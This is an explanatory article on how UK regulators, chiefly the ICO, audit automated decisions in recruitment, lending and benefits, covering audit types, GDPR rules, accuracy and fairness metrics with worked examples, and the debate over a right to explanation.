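# How regulators audit automated decisions: frameworks for accuracy, fairness, explanation and safety

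## What it means to audit an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, either alone or together with human staff. Employers use such software to screen job applications, lenders use it to approve or refuse credit, and public bodies use it to decide who receives a benefit. Some of it follows a short list of fixed rules. Much of the rest relies on machine learning, in which a developer builds a statistical model from a large set of past cases and applies it to new people. An audit checks such a system, or the organisation that runs it, against set criteria, such as how often the results are right or whether some groups fare worse than others.

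Insurers have used data about other people to make predictions about individuals since the nineteenth century, at first with pen and paper. Machine learning made the predictive models more complex and much cheaper to produce. *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, a February 2020 draft from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), attributes the recent concern to those two changes. The ICO began work on an audit framework for AI in 2019, and was the UK's data protection regulator until its functions passed to the Information Commission on 30 September 2026.

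### From old CVs to a rejection letter

A supplier can build a tool that ranks job applicants by collecting old CVs, with a record of what became of each one, and fitting a model that gives high scores to CVs resembling the successful ones. Any bias in the old decisions carries over into the scores. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, gives the example of a call centre whose supplier trained the software on test CVs mostly from men. The software tends to approve men and reject similarly qualified women. Bias can arise even when the model isn't given applicants' sex or race. A tool that marks down gaps in employment will disadvantage parents, carers and people who have been ill for a long time, a risk that the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) lists for screening tools. An examiner can ask where the CVs came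 from, how they divide by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, and whether the recorded outcome measures ability or only earlier recruiters' preferences. Sometimes there are no training data. According to the same government guidance, most screening tools score applicants by keyword search, using criteria the employer sets, and in that case the examiner should read the criteria.

Next, an examiner can test the tool's scores by running CVs with known answers through it and counting the mistakes, both overall and for each group of applicants. A tool that does well in the supplier's tests may do worse at a new employer. In one of the government's worked examples, a ranking tool performs 20% worse in the employer's pilot than in the supplier's tests, and the supplier suspects the way the employer has labelled its data. In another, tests show that a CV-scoring tool may disadvantage disabled and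 neurodivergent applicants. The buyer goes ahead, but sends everyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer. This helps only applicants who are willing to declare a disability, so an examiner would also want to check whether applicants are willing to do so.

A score has no effect until the employer attaches a rule to it. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which people who score or rank highly may go on to an interview, and an application below a set threshold may fail before any recruiter sees it. Moving the threshold changes which applications fail even if the model doesn't change, so an examiner needs to know who chose the threshold and on what evidence.

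The ICO's draft recruitment guidance gives the example of an employer that puts 20,000 applications through software with 99.9% accuracy and expects to lose 20 suitable candidates. That figure is right only if all 20 mistakes are wrongful rejections. An accuracy rate gives only the total number of mistakes, and some of the 20 could be unsuitable people whom the software let through, so an examiner has to ask for the two kinds of error separately. The rate also doesn't show what share of suitable applicants were rejected. Twenty wrongful rejections would be 10% of suitable applicants if there were 200 of them, and 0.2% if there were 10,000.

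When a job applicant is rejected, an examiner needs to know whether a person or the software made the decision. The ICO contrasts two ways of using an aptitude test that software marks and ranks. In the good example, the company treats the score as one consideration among several, interviews everybody, and leaves the final choice to a person. In the bad example, it rejects the lower half of the ranking without anyone having considered those candidates as a whole. An examiner can tell which approach a company took from its records, especially a log of how often recruiters overrode the software. The ICO still counts the decision as the software's if a recruiter reads every file but has no power to change the outcome. The examiner can also read the rejection letter and the job advert to check whether applicants could have known about the tool, since people cannot contest a process they have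 never heard of.

### Assurance, audit and who does the checking

Assurance is a broader term than audit and came from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation. It covers risk assessments made before development begins, mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and conformity assessments, which check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. It also covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

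An audit is one form of assurance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, usually against standards fixed in advance. In practice, the standards matter most. Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women. That difference becomes an audit finding only if some criterion sets how large a gap is too large. As the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Even with good criteria, an auditor has little to work from if the supplier kept no record of its training data and the employer kept no log of its decisions.

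Four kinds of examiner might assess the ranking tool, and they differ in what they can see and what they stand to gain. The developer sees the most and can inspect the training data, test each version and fix the problems it finds. Outsiders give its findings little weight, partly because firms run internal audits in different ways and partly because, as Verma and colleagues note, firms rarely share the results. The employer, as the customer, knows its own applicants and can run a pilot with them. But it depends on the supplier's documents for information about the model's inner workings. One such document is a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits.

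An independent firm has more distance, but the company under audit usually pays it and agrees the scope. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) describes an audit of HireVue, which sells interview software, by the audit firm ORCAA. HireVue announced that the audit had found no bias in its assessments. Press reports then revealed that the two had agreed to examine only one particular use, which left out the facial analysis that critics worried about. An audit of Pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, went better. Researchers at Northeastern University carried it out jointly with the company, on terms that protected their independence and freedom to publish. They found that the algorithms were not wholly free of bias, but did implement the fairness guarantees the company advertised and satisfied the four-fifths rule. This American rule of thumb treats a group's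 selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate.

Regulators do not have to rely on a company's voluntary cooperation. In 2022 the ICO's powers included on-site tests, interviews and the recovery of evidence. But regulators lack capacity, and several of the experts who spoke to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum doubted that regulators could ever audit algorithms on the scale required. The Forum noted that a regulator loses some control over the process if it delegates the work to private auditors, and thought third-party audit might work better as a complement to official scrutiny than as a replacement for it.

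### Governance, empirical and technical audits

The Forum brings together four UK regulators: the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. Its discussion paper set no policy, but it divided audits into three types that are useful for comparing what regulators have tried since.

A governance audit looks at policies, records and responsibilities. For the ranking tool, the auditor would read the supplier contract and the risk assessments, find out who approved the cut-off, and check whether recruiters scrutinise the ranking or just accept it. This can show that nobody was in charge, or that human review was documented but not carried out, but not whether the tool shortlists fewer women than it should. Some of the academics and companies that the Forum consulted thought that audits already relied too heavily on documentation,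 and wanted statistical tests.

An empirical audit measures effects from inputs and outputs. The auditor might send in pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or compare shortlisting rates across past applicants. Journalists and academics favour the method because it does not require access to the model. The best-known case is the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica compared the predictions with what defendants did over the following two years and reported racial bias. The developer replied that there was no bias under a different definition of fairness. That comparison cannot be fully reproduced in hiring, because a rejected applicant never does the job and nobody can observe whether the rejection was a mistake. An empirical audit of the ranking tool can therefore show that groups fare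 differently more easily than it can show that the tool is wrong about individuals. It also does not generally reveal what causes a problem or how to fix it, and the Forum suggested that regulators might use it as a first step before a technical audit.

In a technical audit, the examiner inspects the system's training data, its code, the quantity the developer set the model to optimise, and the measures against bias. This kind of audit could trace a gap between men and women to, say, the weight the model places on unbroken employment. It takes time and scarce skills, and companies often resist it by citing trade secrets. Even willing companies may have little to show, since some download open-source code, add their own data and never record where the code came from. Even with full access, an auditor can't test a machine-learning model on every possible CV, so can only produce statistics about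 its performance, and can't learn from the code or data what recruiters do with the scores.

All three types also go out of date. Some developers retrain their models weekly or even daily, and the old test results may no longer hold afterwards. A certificate applies only to the use the auditor examined, so good results for a ranking tool on call-centre applicants don't show that it works for engineers.

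### The law beneath the first frameworks

The criteria in the earliest frameworks came mostly from data protection law, particularly the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It took effect in May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data (information about identifiable people), and its principles apply whether software makes the decision or only helps make it.

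Five of the principles apply directly to the ranking tool. *Lawfulness* means that the employer needs a recognised legal ground for using the data, such as consent or its own legitimate interests, and must meet a further condition for sensitive information such as ethnic origin or health. *Fairness* means handling data in ways that people would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm to them. *Transparency* means telling applicants, in terms they can follow, what happens to their information. *Accuracy* means keeping personal data correct and up to date, which the ICO distinguishes from statistical accuracy, or how often a model's answers are right. A wrong degree on an applicant's record breaches the accuracy principle. The law does not require a model to be right every time, but frequent mistakes would count against it under fairness. *Minimisation* means using no more data than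 the purpose needs. This conflicts with statistical accuracy, because a model generally improves with data on more people and more facts about each of them, and every addition increases the risk to those people.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing is a controller, and one that processes data on another's instructions is a processor. Their responsibilities differ accordingly. An employer that collects applications and chooses to rank them is a controller. A supplier that scores them on the employer's behalf is usually a processor, but it can take on a controller's responsibilities without noticing. If it keeps the applicants' data to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that activity. If it gives customers no say over which features the model uses, or over the balance between wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting people, it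 may be a joint controller with them. The ICO's *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024) tells recruiters to record these roles clearly in the contract, but an examiner still has to find out who made the decisions in practice, because the contract's labels do not determine the roles.

The controller must also complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The ICO placed AI on its list of such processing, so the ranking tool needs one. By the ICO's account the document should:

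- describe the flow of data and the points at which a decision affects someone
- explain any margin of error that could make the results unfair
- record how far humans take part, and at what stage
- justify the tool as necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- score each risk by likelihood and severity, with the measures against it and the risk that remains

The employer should also normally seek applicants' views. If it cannot reduce a remaining high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. It should revise the assessment when circumstances change. The DPIA is a convenient starting point for an auditor because it commits the employer to claims that someone can test, although it is still the employer's account of its own system.

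Article 22 of the GDPR, as it stood in 2018, gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, part of the explanatory preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), gave the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. Such decisions were allowed if they were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, the controller had to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorised such decisions had to include its own safeguards. Decisions could use sensitive data only with safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a substantial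 public interest.

A "right not to be subject" to something could mean either that applicants must object before it protects them or that employers may not do the thing in the first place. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, took the second view in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an employer needed one of the exceptions before using the tool. The UK replaced the article in February 2026 with rules that permit most such decisions subject to safeguards.

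Whether Article 22 applied then depended on the word "solely". Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's digest of the guidelines, reports that human oversight had to be more than a token gesture, and that the person exercising it needed the authority and competence to change the decision. With the same ranking tool, Article 22 therefore covered an applicant whom the cut-off eliminated automatically, but not one whom a recruiter rejected after properly considering the whole application, including the score.

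### Why a data regulator took on AI

The ICO regulates AI through its remit over personal data, since software can hardly rank, score or reject people without information about them. It was given no separate mandate for AI. *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment*, the ICO's March 2026 report on automated decision-making (ADM), states that in hiring the remit applies wherever employers use personal information to make or support decisions. In *A call for participation*, McDougall (2019), then the ICO's executive director for technology policy, invited organisations to help develop the audit framework and pointed to applications already spreading through health care, recruitment and commerce. The 2020 draft was meant to give the ICO's own investigators a method and to show organisations how to audit themselves.

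The same remit also limited the method. The ICO wrote that the framework covered only data protection and did not supply general ethical principles for AI. The framework included discrimination, largely through the fairness principle, although equality law has its own regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Data protection law also gives rights mainly to individuals. An applicant can demand her data or contest her rejection, but if a tool slightly lowers the chances of every woman who applies, each may be unable to show that the decision about her was wrong. Some critics told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum that the law lacks remedies for groups, and that this makes harm across a whole system harder to detect.

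## The UK data regulator's audit framework: accuracy and fairness, 2019–2023

The ICO developed its audit framework largely in public. When McDougall called for participants in March 2019, he wanted comments from the start. Reuben Binns, the regulator's first research fellow in AI, led the team that would write the framework. Over the next eight months the ICO published blog posts, each on one kind of risk, in which it suggested measures against the risk and invited replies. By October it had published eleven, on subjects including human review, accuracy and attacks that extract personal data from a model.

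Organisations often told the ICO that they had no appetite for data protection risk. McDougall replied in the last post of the series, *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, that this was unlikely to be achievable. A firm that uses AI often has to balance requirements such as accuracy and fairness against each other, and accepting no risk might stop it from using AI. The framework is therefore a method for identifying risks, reducing them and justifying what remains. Organisations must still comply with the law where risks are low, and they may have to abandon a project if they can't reduce its risks enough.

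The ICO published draft guidance on its AI auditing framework on 19 February 2020. The draft ran to more than 100 pages and, according to Global Compliance News' *UK ICO publishes draft guidance on AI auditing framework* (2020), was not intended to add to the legal obligations in the GDPR. The final version, published in July 2020, largely followed the draft's structure, according to *New ICO guidance on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. In March 2023 the ICO reorganised the guidance around the data protection principles and added a good deal on fairness, because UK companies had asked for clearer requirements. It left the explanation of individual decisions mainly to separate guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute.

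### How a risk becomes a set of controls

*An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) divided the framework into two parts. The first, governance and accountability, covered the measures an organisation must have in place to comply with data protection law. The second covered areas in which AI creates particular risks, with suitable ways of managing each. In the 2020 draft, accountability became the first of four parts. The other three covered the AI-specific risks: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; security and data minimisation; and individual rights. The ICO told senior managers that they could not delegate any of this to data scientists or engineers.

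Most of the risk areas in the draft end with a statement of what could go wrong and a list of controls, which are measures to prevent, detect or correct it. One risk is that inaccurate outputs lead to unfair or negative outcomes for people and breach the fairness principle. This could happen if a benefits office bought software that wrongly flagged claims for fraud investigation. The ICO lists sixteen controls against this risk.

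Seven of the measures are preventative, and the office applies them before the tool can do harm. It sets rules for keeping training and test data correct, representative and up to date. It trains the staff involved and records how it chose them. It separates duties so that only authorised people can sign off changes that affect accuracy, and it records who has the authority to approve the tool itself. In its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), it assesses how much each kind of error matters. It checks that the supplier's product meets its accuracy requirements and allows regular retesting. It also tests the tool before launch and keeps the results.

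The six detective controls are meant to find errors once the tool is running. The office tests the tool again after launch, compares its performance with what was expected, and runs it on new data to see whether the results hold. Staff review a sample of decisions by hand and record how they chose the sample. The office logs complaints and rights requests about wrong outputs, deals with each one, and looks for patterns across them. It also keeps checking the supplier's performance against the contract.

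When the office finds a problem, it has three corrective controls. It can retrain the model with better data, another algorithm or a different balance between the two kinds of error, and it can retrain the developers. It should also change the wrong decision and check whether the same fault affected anyone else. This last control matters most to claimants, because improving the model does not restore payments that have already stopped.

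An auditor could check all sixteen controls, but most of the preventative ones would yield only documents. The tests and the hand-reviewed sample would provide evidence about the tool itself, but the ICO set no score that the tool had to reach. The lists also show signs of haste. The discrimination list includes approval of the training data before use as both a preventative and a detective control, although approval before launch can't detect a fault that appears afterwards. The ICO kept the basic method in its later audit toolkit, where *Governance and accountability in AI* pairs each risk with a control measure.

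### Statistical accuracy

The ICO warns that a system's overall statistical accuracy is not a particularly useful figure. The benefits office shows why. Say it receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The tool catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims. The results fit in a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
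| Flagged | 180 (true positives) | 980 (false positives) | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 8,820 (true negatives) | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 180 + 8,820 = 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, so its accuracy is 90%. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,800 honest claims and score 98%, but it would catch no fraud. The ICO makes the same point with a spam filter. If 90% of the emails in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels every email as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

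The ICO recommends two other measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). Here it is 180 ÷ 1,160, about 15.5%.
- Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the tool flags, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). Here it is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%.

So about 84 of every 100 people the tool flags have done nothing wrong. The tool wrongly flags only a modest share of honest claimants, but they outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so there are far more false alarms than frauds. An office can't see this from the supplier's accuracy figure alone.

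Raising precision usually lowers recall. Suppose the office raises the threshold for a flag, and the tool then catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims. It now flags 140 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones, so precision rises to about 59%, but the number of missed frauds rises from 20 to 60. The draft mentions F-1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which rises from about 0.26 to 0.64 in this example. F-1 gives the two measures equal weight, though the office may have good reason to give one more weight than the other.

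The ICO advises giving priority to avoiding the errors with the worst consequences. If a flag only prompts a caseworker to look at the file, 980 false alarms take up staff time and cause some worry, but if it stops payments, they could leave hundreds of honest people without money. In the ICO's example of a CV filter, a false positive gives an unqualified candidate a pointless interview, and a false negative denies a qualified one the chance of a job. The people being assessed therefore suffer most from false negatives in hiring and from false positives in fraud detection, so an auditor can't tell which figure to worry about without knowing what "positive" means in that system.

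All of these measures need a ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers. Developers can compare the results of a tool that detects tumours with patients' known outcomes. For a tool that detects offensive posts, the ICO warns that a high score may mean only that the tool agrees with the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data. In fraud detection, if investigators look only at flagged claims, nobody finds the 20 frauds that the tool missed, and the office can't calculate recall. The hand-reviewed sample among the detective controls could supply the missing data if it included a random selection of unflagged claims.

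A system's accuracy can also decline over time, because the people who apply may change, or may change their behaviour in response to the system, as fraudsters often do. The ICO tells organisations to monitor these changes, which engineers call drift, and to decide in advance how much drift should trigger retraining. If the skills a job requires change every two years, the employer should expect to reconsider its CV-scoring model at least that often. Monitoring should be more frequent where mistakes would do more harm.

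Organisations should also label outputs in their records as statistically informed guesses. At a precision of 15.5%, only that share of flagged claimants are fraudsters, so a file that described one as a fraudster would usually be wrong. The ICO requires only that a system be "sufficiently statistically accurate" for its purpose, and sets no minimum percentage. An auditor can therefore check only whether the benefits office chose sensible measures, set its own minimum and met it.

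### Legal fairness and algorithmic fairness

The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) applies the legal principle of fairness to both how an organisation processes personal data and the outcome. The principle requires that the processing be what people would reasonably expect and not cause them unjustified harm. The 2023 update warns against confusing this principle with algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science that measures how a model distributes its predictions or errors between groups.

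A tool can pass a statistical fairness test and still be unfair. An employer might use fairness statistics to check whether its software shortlists too many men or women, but those figures do not account for the candidates' suitability or the terms of the job. A statistical gap between groups is also not always unlawful. In the ICO's main example, a bank's credit model gives women lower scores. This may be lawful under the Equality Act 2010, the UK's main discrimination statute, if the bank can show that the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

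The bank could have ended up with such a model in several ways. If fewer women applied for loans in the past, the model will mostly fit the patterns that predict repayment by men, and may underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often. Past prejudice among loan officers can also carry over into the model, as it can from old CVs. Deleting sex from the data won't necessarily remove the bias. The ICO gives the example of a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies in a sector where more women work part-time.

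In the 2020 draft the ICO grouped the statistical measures of fairness under three headings. Written with the counts from the confusion matrix, for each group separately, they are:

| Measure | Condition for fairness | Quantity to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-classification | The model does not use protected characteristics such as sex or race, or sometimes close substitutes for them | None: the test is which inputs the model uses |
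| Outcome parity | Groups receive positive predictions at the same rate | (true positives + false positives) ÷ everyone in the group |
| Error parity, false positives | People without the predicted property face the same risk of a wrong flag | false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) |
| Error parity, false negatives | People with the property face the same risk of a miss | false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives) |
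| Equal calibration | The same score means the same real likelihood | in each score band, people with the property ÷ everyone in the band |

The draft describes parity as "equal numbers" of outcomes or errors. This works only for groups of the same size, so the table uses rates. If a tool gives only a yes or a no, everyone it flags is in one band, and equal calibration for that band means equal precision across groups.

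The measures conflict whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who truly have the property. For example, a lender refuses anyone its software predicts will default, and has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A 30% would default, and in group B 10%. In both groups the software correctly flags 80% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of those who would repay, so it satisfies error parity exactly.

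| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Would repay | 700 | 900 |
| Defaulters refused | 240 | 80 |
| Good payers refused | 70 | 90 |
| Share of group refused | 31% | 17% |
| Precision | 240 ÷ 310 = 77% | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |

A refusal is correct about three times in four in group A and less than half the time in group B. The reason is visible in the formula for precision. With base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* (another name for recall) and false positive rate *f*:

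precision = *tb* ÷ (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, precision must also differ, unless the tool never refuses a good payer. To raise group B's precision to 77% while still catching 80% of its defaulters, the lender would have to cut the share of group B's good payers it wrongly refuses from 10% to about 2.6%. Good payers in group A would then be nearly four times as likely as those in group B to be wrongly refused a loan.

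Outcome parity also fails, since the lender refuses 31% of group A and 17% of group B. If it refused 310 people in group B to match group A, at least 210 of them would be good payers, because group B has only 100 defaulters. If it instead refused only 170 people in group A, at least 130 defaulters in that group would get loans, compared with 60 now.

In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, ProPublica compared error rates and the developer answered with figures on precision. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which comparison mattered. Auditors also need to ask where the base rates come from. A lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so if it used to turn away reliable applicants from group A, its records don't show whether they would have repaid.

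The ICO told organisations to consider these conflicts carefully before choosing a measure, and to document and justify their approach. It did not rank the measures, so a lender can pick whichever one its model already satisfies, unless an auditor asks how the model performs on the others and why the lender rejected them.

### Reducing bias and managing trade-offs

Developers can address bias in a model at three points. Before training, they can change the data, for example by adding more loan applications from women. During training, they can change the learning process so that training optimises for accuracy while keeping a measure of discrimination low. After training, they can modify the finished model. The 2023 guidance calls these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and warns that they may not match UK discrimination law and may sometimes contradict it. Building separate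 models for men and women could make each more accurate, but the draft pointed out that treating the sexes differently can itself be illegal, as it is in setting car insurance premiums.

Testing for bias usually requires the data that privacy law protects most. An employer can test for differences by age or sex without meeting any special condition, but religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation count as special category data. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer collects the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants to check whether its CV-scoring tool underrates some of them. It can rely on a provision in UK law for monitoring equality of opportunity, but that provision doesn't cover decisions about particular individuals. In the draft, the ICO suggested that a tool might treat disabled applicants more fairly if it had data on their disability, since it could then allow for the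 disability's effect on the rest of the application. But if the decision were fully automated, the employer would need explicit consent or a different public-interest ground, so the law made it harder to correct a bias this way than to measure it.

Reducing bias may also reduce accuracy. A bank that equalises approval rates between men and women may make more mistakes overall, as the lender's figures show. But when a model performs badly for a minority because it was trained on too few of them, collecting more data can improve both accuracy and fairness, though the people who supply the data lose some privacy. The 2023 guidance supports collecting the data if the organisation can show that it is useful for protecting minorities.

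The 2020 draft offered a graph for choices like these. An organisation would plot each possible design as a point, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other. The best available designs form a curve, from which a senior manager can see how much privacy the organisation gives up for each gain in accuracy. The organisation can also set a minimum on each axis. If no design meets both minimums, the organisation should not deploy any of them, and should instead look for other data, redefine the problem or give up on using AI for it.

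The graph presented decisions clearly to managers, but its privacy axis had no unit. The draft suggested factors such as the amount of data, its sensitivity and the number of people affected, without a way to combine them into one scale. An organisation could therefore move the points by changing the weight it gave each factor. Several respondents to the consultation doubted that the mathematical methods would work in practice. The ICO agreed that they were less helpful than it had first thought and removed the worked example.

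In the final guidance, the regulator also replaced "trade-offs" with "competing interests" as its term for conflicts between data protection requirements, because "trade-offs" might suggest that an organisation can give up one legal duty in exchange for another. The older term still appears in places in the 2023 text.

The draft gave more concrete advice on managing bias over time. An organisation that replaces an older process with AI should consider running both for a while, and investigate any significant difference in how they treat protected groups. It should also set limits in advance on how far performance may vary, including a point at which it will stop using the system. An auditor can check the system's performance against these limits, even though the organisation chooses them.

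### What the consultation changed

The ICO extended the consultation's deadline of 1 April 2020 by a month because of the pandemic, and received 65 responses. Twenty came from the private sector and only two from public bodies, though 30 respondents did not give a sector. Forty found the risk statements and controls useful and nine did not. Respondents were more divided over the section on lawfulness, fairness and transparency, which 21 thought was pitched about right, 20 too vague and seven too detailed. Horizon's *Response to ICO consultation on the draft AI* (2020), from a university research institute, rated the section on individual rights too vague and asked for an explanation of what organisations could submit for certification.

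Some respondents questioned whether the ICO had the power to audit algorithms. It replied that the Data Protection Act 2018 allowed it, in some cases, to recover and analyse evidence, including AI systems themselves. Other respondents couldn't tell whether they were reading law or advice, which mattered because the ICO's investigators would use the same document to judge them. The final guidance uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice.

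The ICO's draft stated that any use of AI on personal data legally required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Respondents objected that this misread the law. The ICO accepted that some uses would not be risky enough to require a DPIA, but still expected the vast majority to need one, and told organisations to document their reasons if they decided against it.

Respondents also made a more fundamental criticism, that an organisation could follow the ICO's advice on fairness and still breach the Equality Act. They added that some of the statistical techniques in the draft would not reduce that risk. The ICO agreed and narrowed its claims. By 2023 it was telling readers that complying with either data protection law or equality law does not guarantee compliance with the other. This is a serious limit for an audit method, because a recruiter with a clean result on data protection fairness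 would still not know whether a rejected applicant could sue for discrimination.

The ICO kept its position on outsourcing. Some respondents thought organisations might be unable to honour people's rights if their suppliers didn't provide the necessary information or functions. The ICO answered that a controller must choose a service that lets it meet its obligations, and that a badly designed product does not change those obligations.

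### An academic critique

Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama (2021), in *AI auditing and impact assessment*, welcomed the framework for combining technical checks with governance, but doubted its basis. The ICO had applied rights designed for personal data to the effects of AI, and they asked whether those rights fit these effects or whether the data protection framework needs to change. They argued that privacy and fairness can conflict directly, because checking a system for racial bias requires data about race. They preferred a negotiated balance between privacy and fairness to making AI conform to data protection rules. The ICO could hardly adopt this approach in guidance, since it has no power to waive the law it enforces. Its later support for collecting extra data to protect minorities partly meets their position.

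Kazim and colleagues also pointed out that the draft's accuracy measures suit classification, where the answer is a category such as fraudulent or honest, but not models that estimate a quantity. If software predicts a claimant's income, an auditor needs to know how many pounds it is usually out by, which precision and recall don't measure. They also wanted advice on standard ways to estimate accuracy reliably, such as cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. The accuracy chapter of the 2023 guidance is mostly old text moved from elsewhere, and its measures are still for classification.

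The ICO also wanted organisations to begin the DPIA at the earliest stage of a project and to describe the system's margins of error in it, but developers can't know those margins until they have built and tested some models. The ICO treats the DPIA as a live document, so an organisation can add the figures later. An auditor should therefore look for a revised version, because an error rate in the first one can be little more than a guess.

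Kazim and colleagues objected that the ICO listed fairness measures and said that they conflict, but did not rank them. They suggested linking measures to sector practice, such as the four-fifths rule in recruitment. This would make audits easier to compare, but the right measure also depends on the consequences of a mistake, which can vary within a sector. They also asked for worked templates and for guidance on types of machine learning that do not train on labelled examples. They noted that start-ups and smaller firms may struggle to assemble the expert teams the ICO has in mind, and suggested that professional bodies might accredit data scientists.

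The article appeared in February 2021 but discusses the draft from a year earlier, and the ICO had already addressed some of its points. Kazim and colleagues wanted a glossary and a clearer account of who should read what, and the final guidance included both. They found the trade-off graph unclear, and the ICO had removed it. They also regretted that transparency did not have its own section; the ICO added one in 2023.

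### The status of the guidance

The guidance is not a statutory code. It uses "must" for existing legal duties and "should" for recommendations, which an organisation can ignore without penalty if it complies with the law another way. The ICO's auditors use the guidance as a basis for their work, so it carries more weight than ordinary advice, but any finding against an organisation still has to rest on the legislation.

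The March 2023 text's passages on solely automated decisions explain Article 22 as it stood before the UK replaced it in February 2026, so readers now have to check them against the new rules. The change affects the advice on accuracy and bias much less, because that advice rests mainly on the general fairness principle, which applies whether or not a person takes part in the decision.

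## Explaining individual decisions, 2017–2026

A person refused a loan by software may want to know why, either to challenge the refusal or to do better next time. Recital 71 of the GDPR says that people should be able to obtain "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but recitals help to interpret a law and are not binding. The word "explanation" does not appear in Article 22, the article on solely automated decisions. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, press reports and some researchers had claimed that it would entitle people to an explanation.

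### The dispute over a right to explanation

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguished two meanings of "explanation". One is an account of how a system works in general. A lender can give this before making a decision, by telling applicants what types of data it considers and how a credit score may affect their interest rate. The other is an account of a single decision, such as an applicant's own score, the facts that counted in her case and their weights. A lender can normally give this only after the decision, although an applicant could predict her result if the model were simple and the lender published all of it.

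Wachter and her co-authors argued that the GDPR required only a general account of how a system makes decisions, which they called a "right to be informed". Article 22's list of safeguards does not include explanation. An earlier draft of the law had included it, and lawmakers appeared to have removed it on purpose. Even a binding right would have covered few decisions, because Article 22 applies only to solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects. They thought the law might be ineffective and proposed changes to strengthen it.

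Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied later that year that the debate had neglected the most relevant text. They argued that Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, create a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the person affected, who probably has no technical training, so they proposed to judge it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They opposed more specific rules, such as a duty always to list the main factors, because these might rule out complex models that a developer could explain in some other way. If a technology could not meet the legal standard, organisations would have to change it or stop using it.

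A privacy notice might state that a bank considers income, debts and payment history. This could satisfy the narrower reading of the law, but it would fail Selbst and Powles's test because a rejected applicant could not tell which of the three had counted against her.

### The ICO and Turing guidance

In April 2018, the UK government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. Hubbard (2019), an ICO policy officer, wrote in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* that the guidance would inform the regulator's audit methodology. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published the final version, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), in May 2020. It is good-practice advice with no statutory force.

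The two bodies considered a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision to be implicit in Articles 15 and 22, since nobody can contest a decision without one. Based on the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, they also expected organisations to explain decisions in which a person played a meaningful part. This extended the advice well beyond the cases debated in 2017.

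They divided explanations into six types. *Rationale* covers the reasons for a decision, and *responsibility* covers who runs the system and who can review the result. *Data* covers the information used, and *fairness* covers the steps taken against bias. *Safety and performance* covers accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and *impact* covers the effects on the person and on society. Each type has a process side, which shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, and an outcome side, which explains a particular result.

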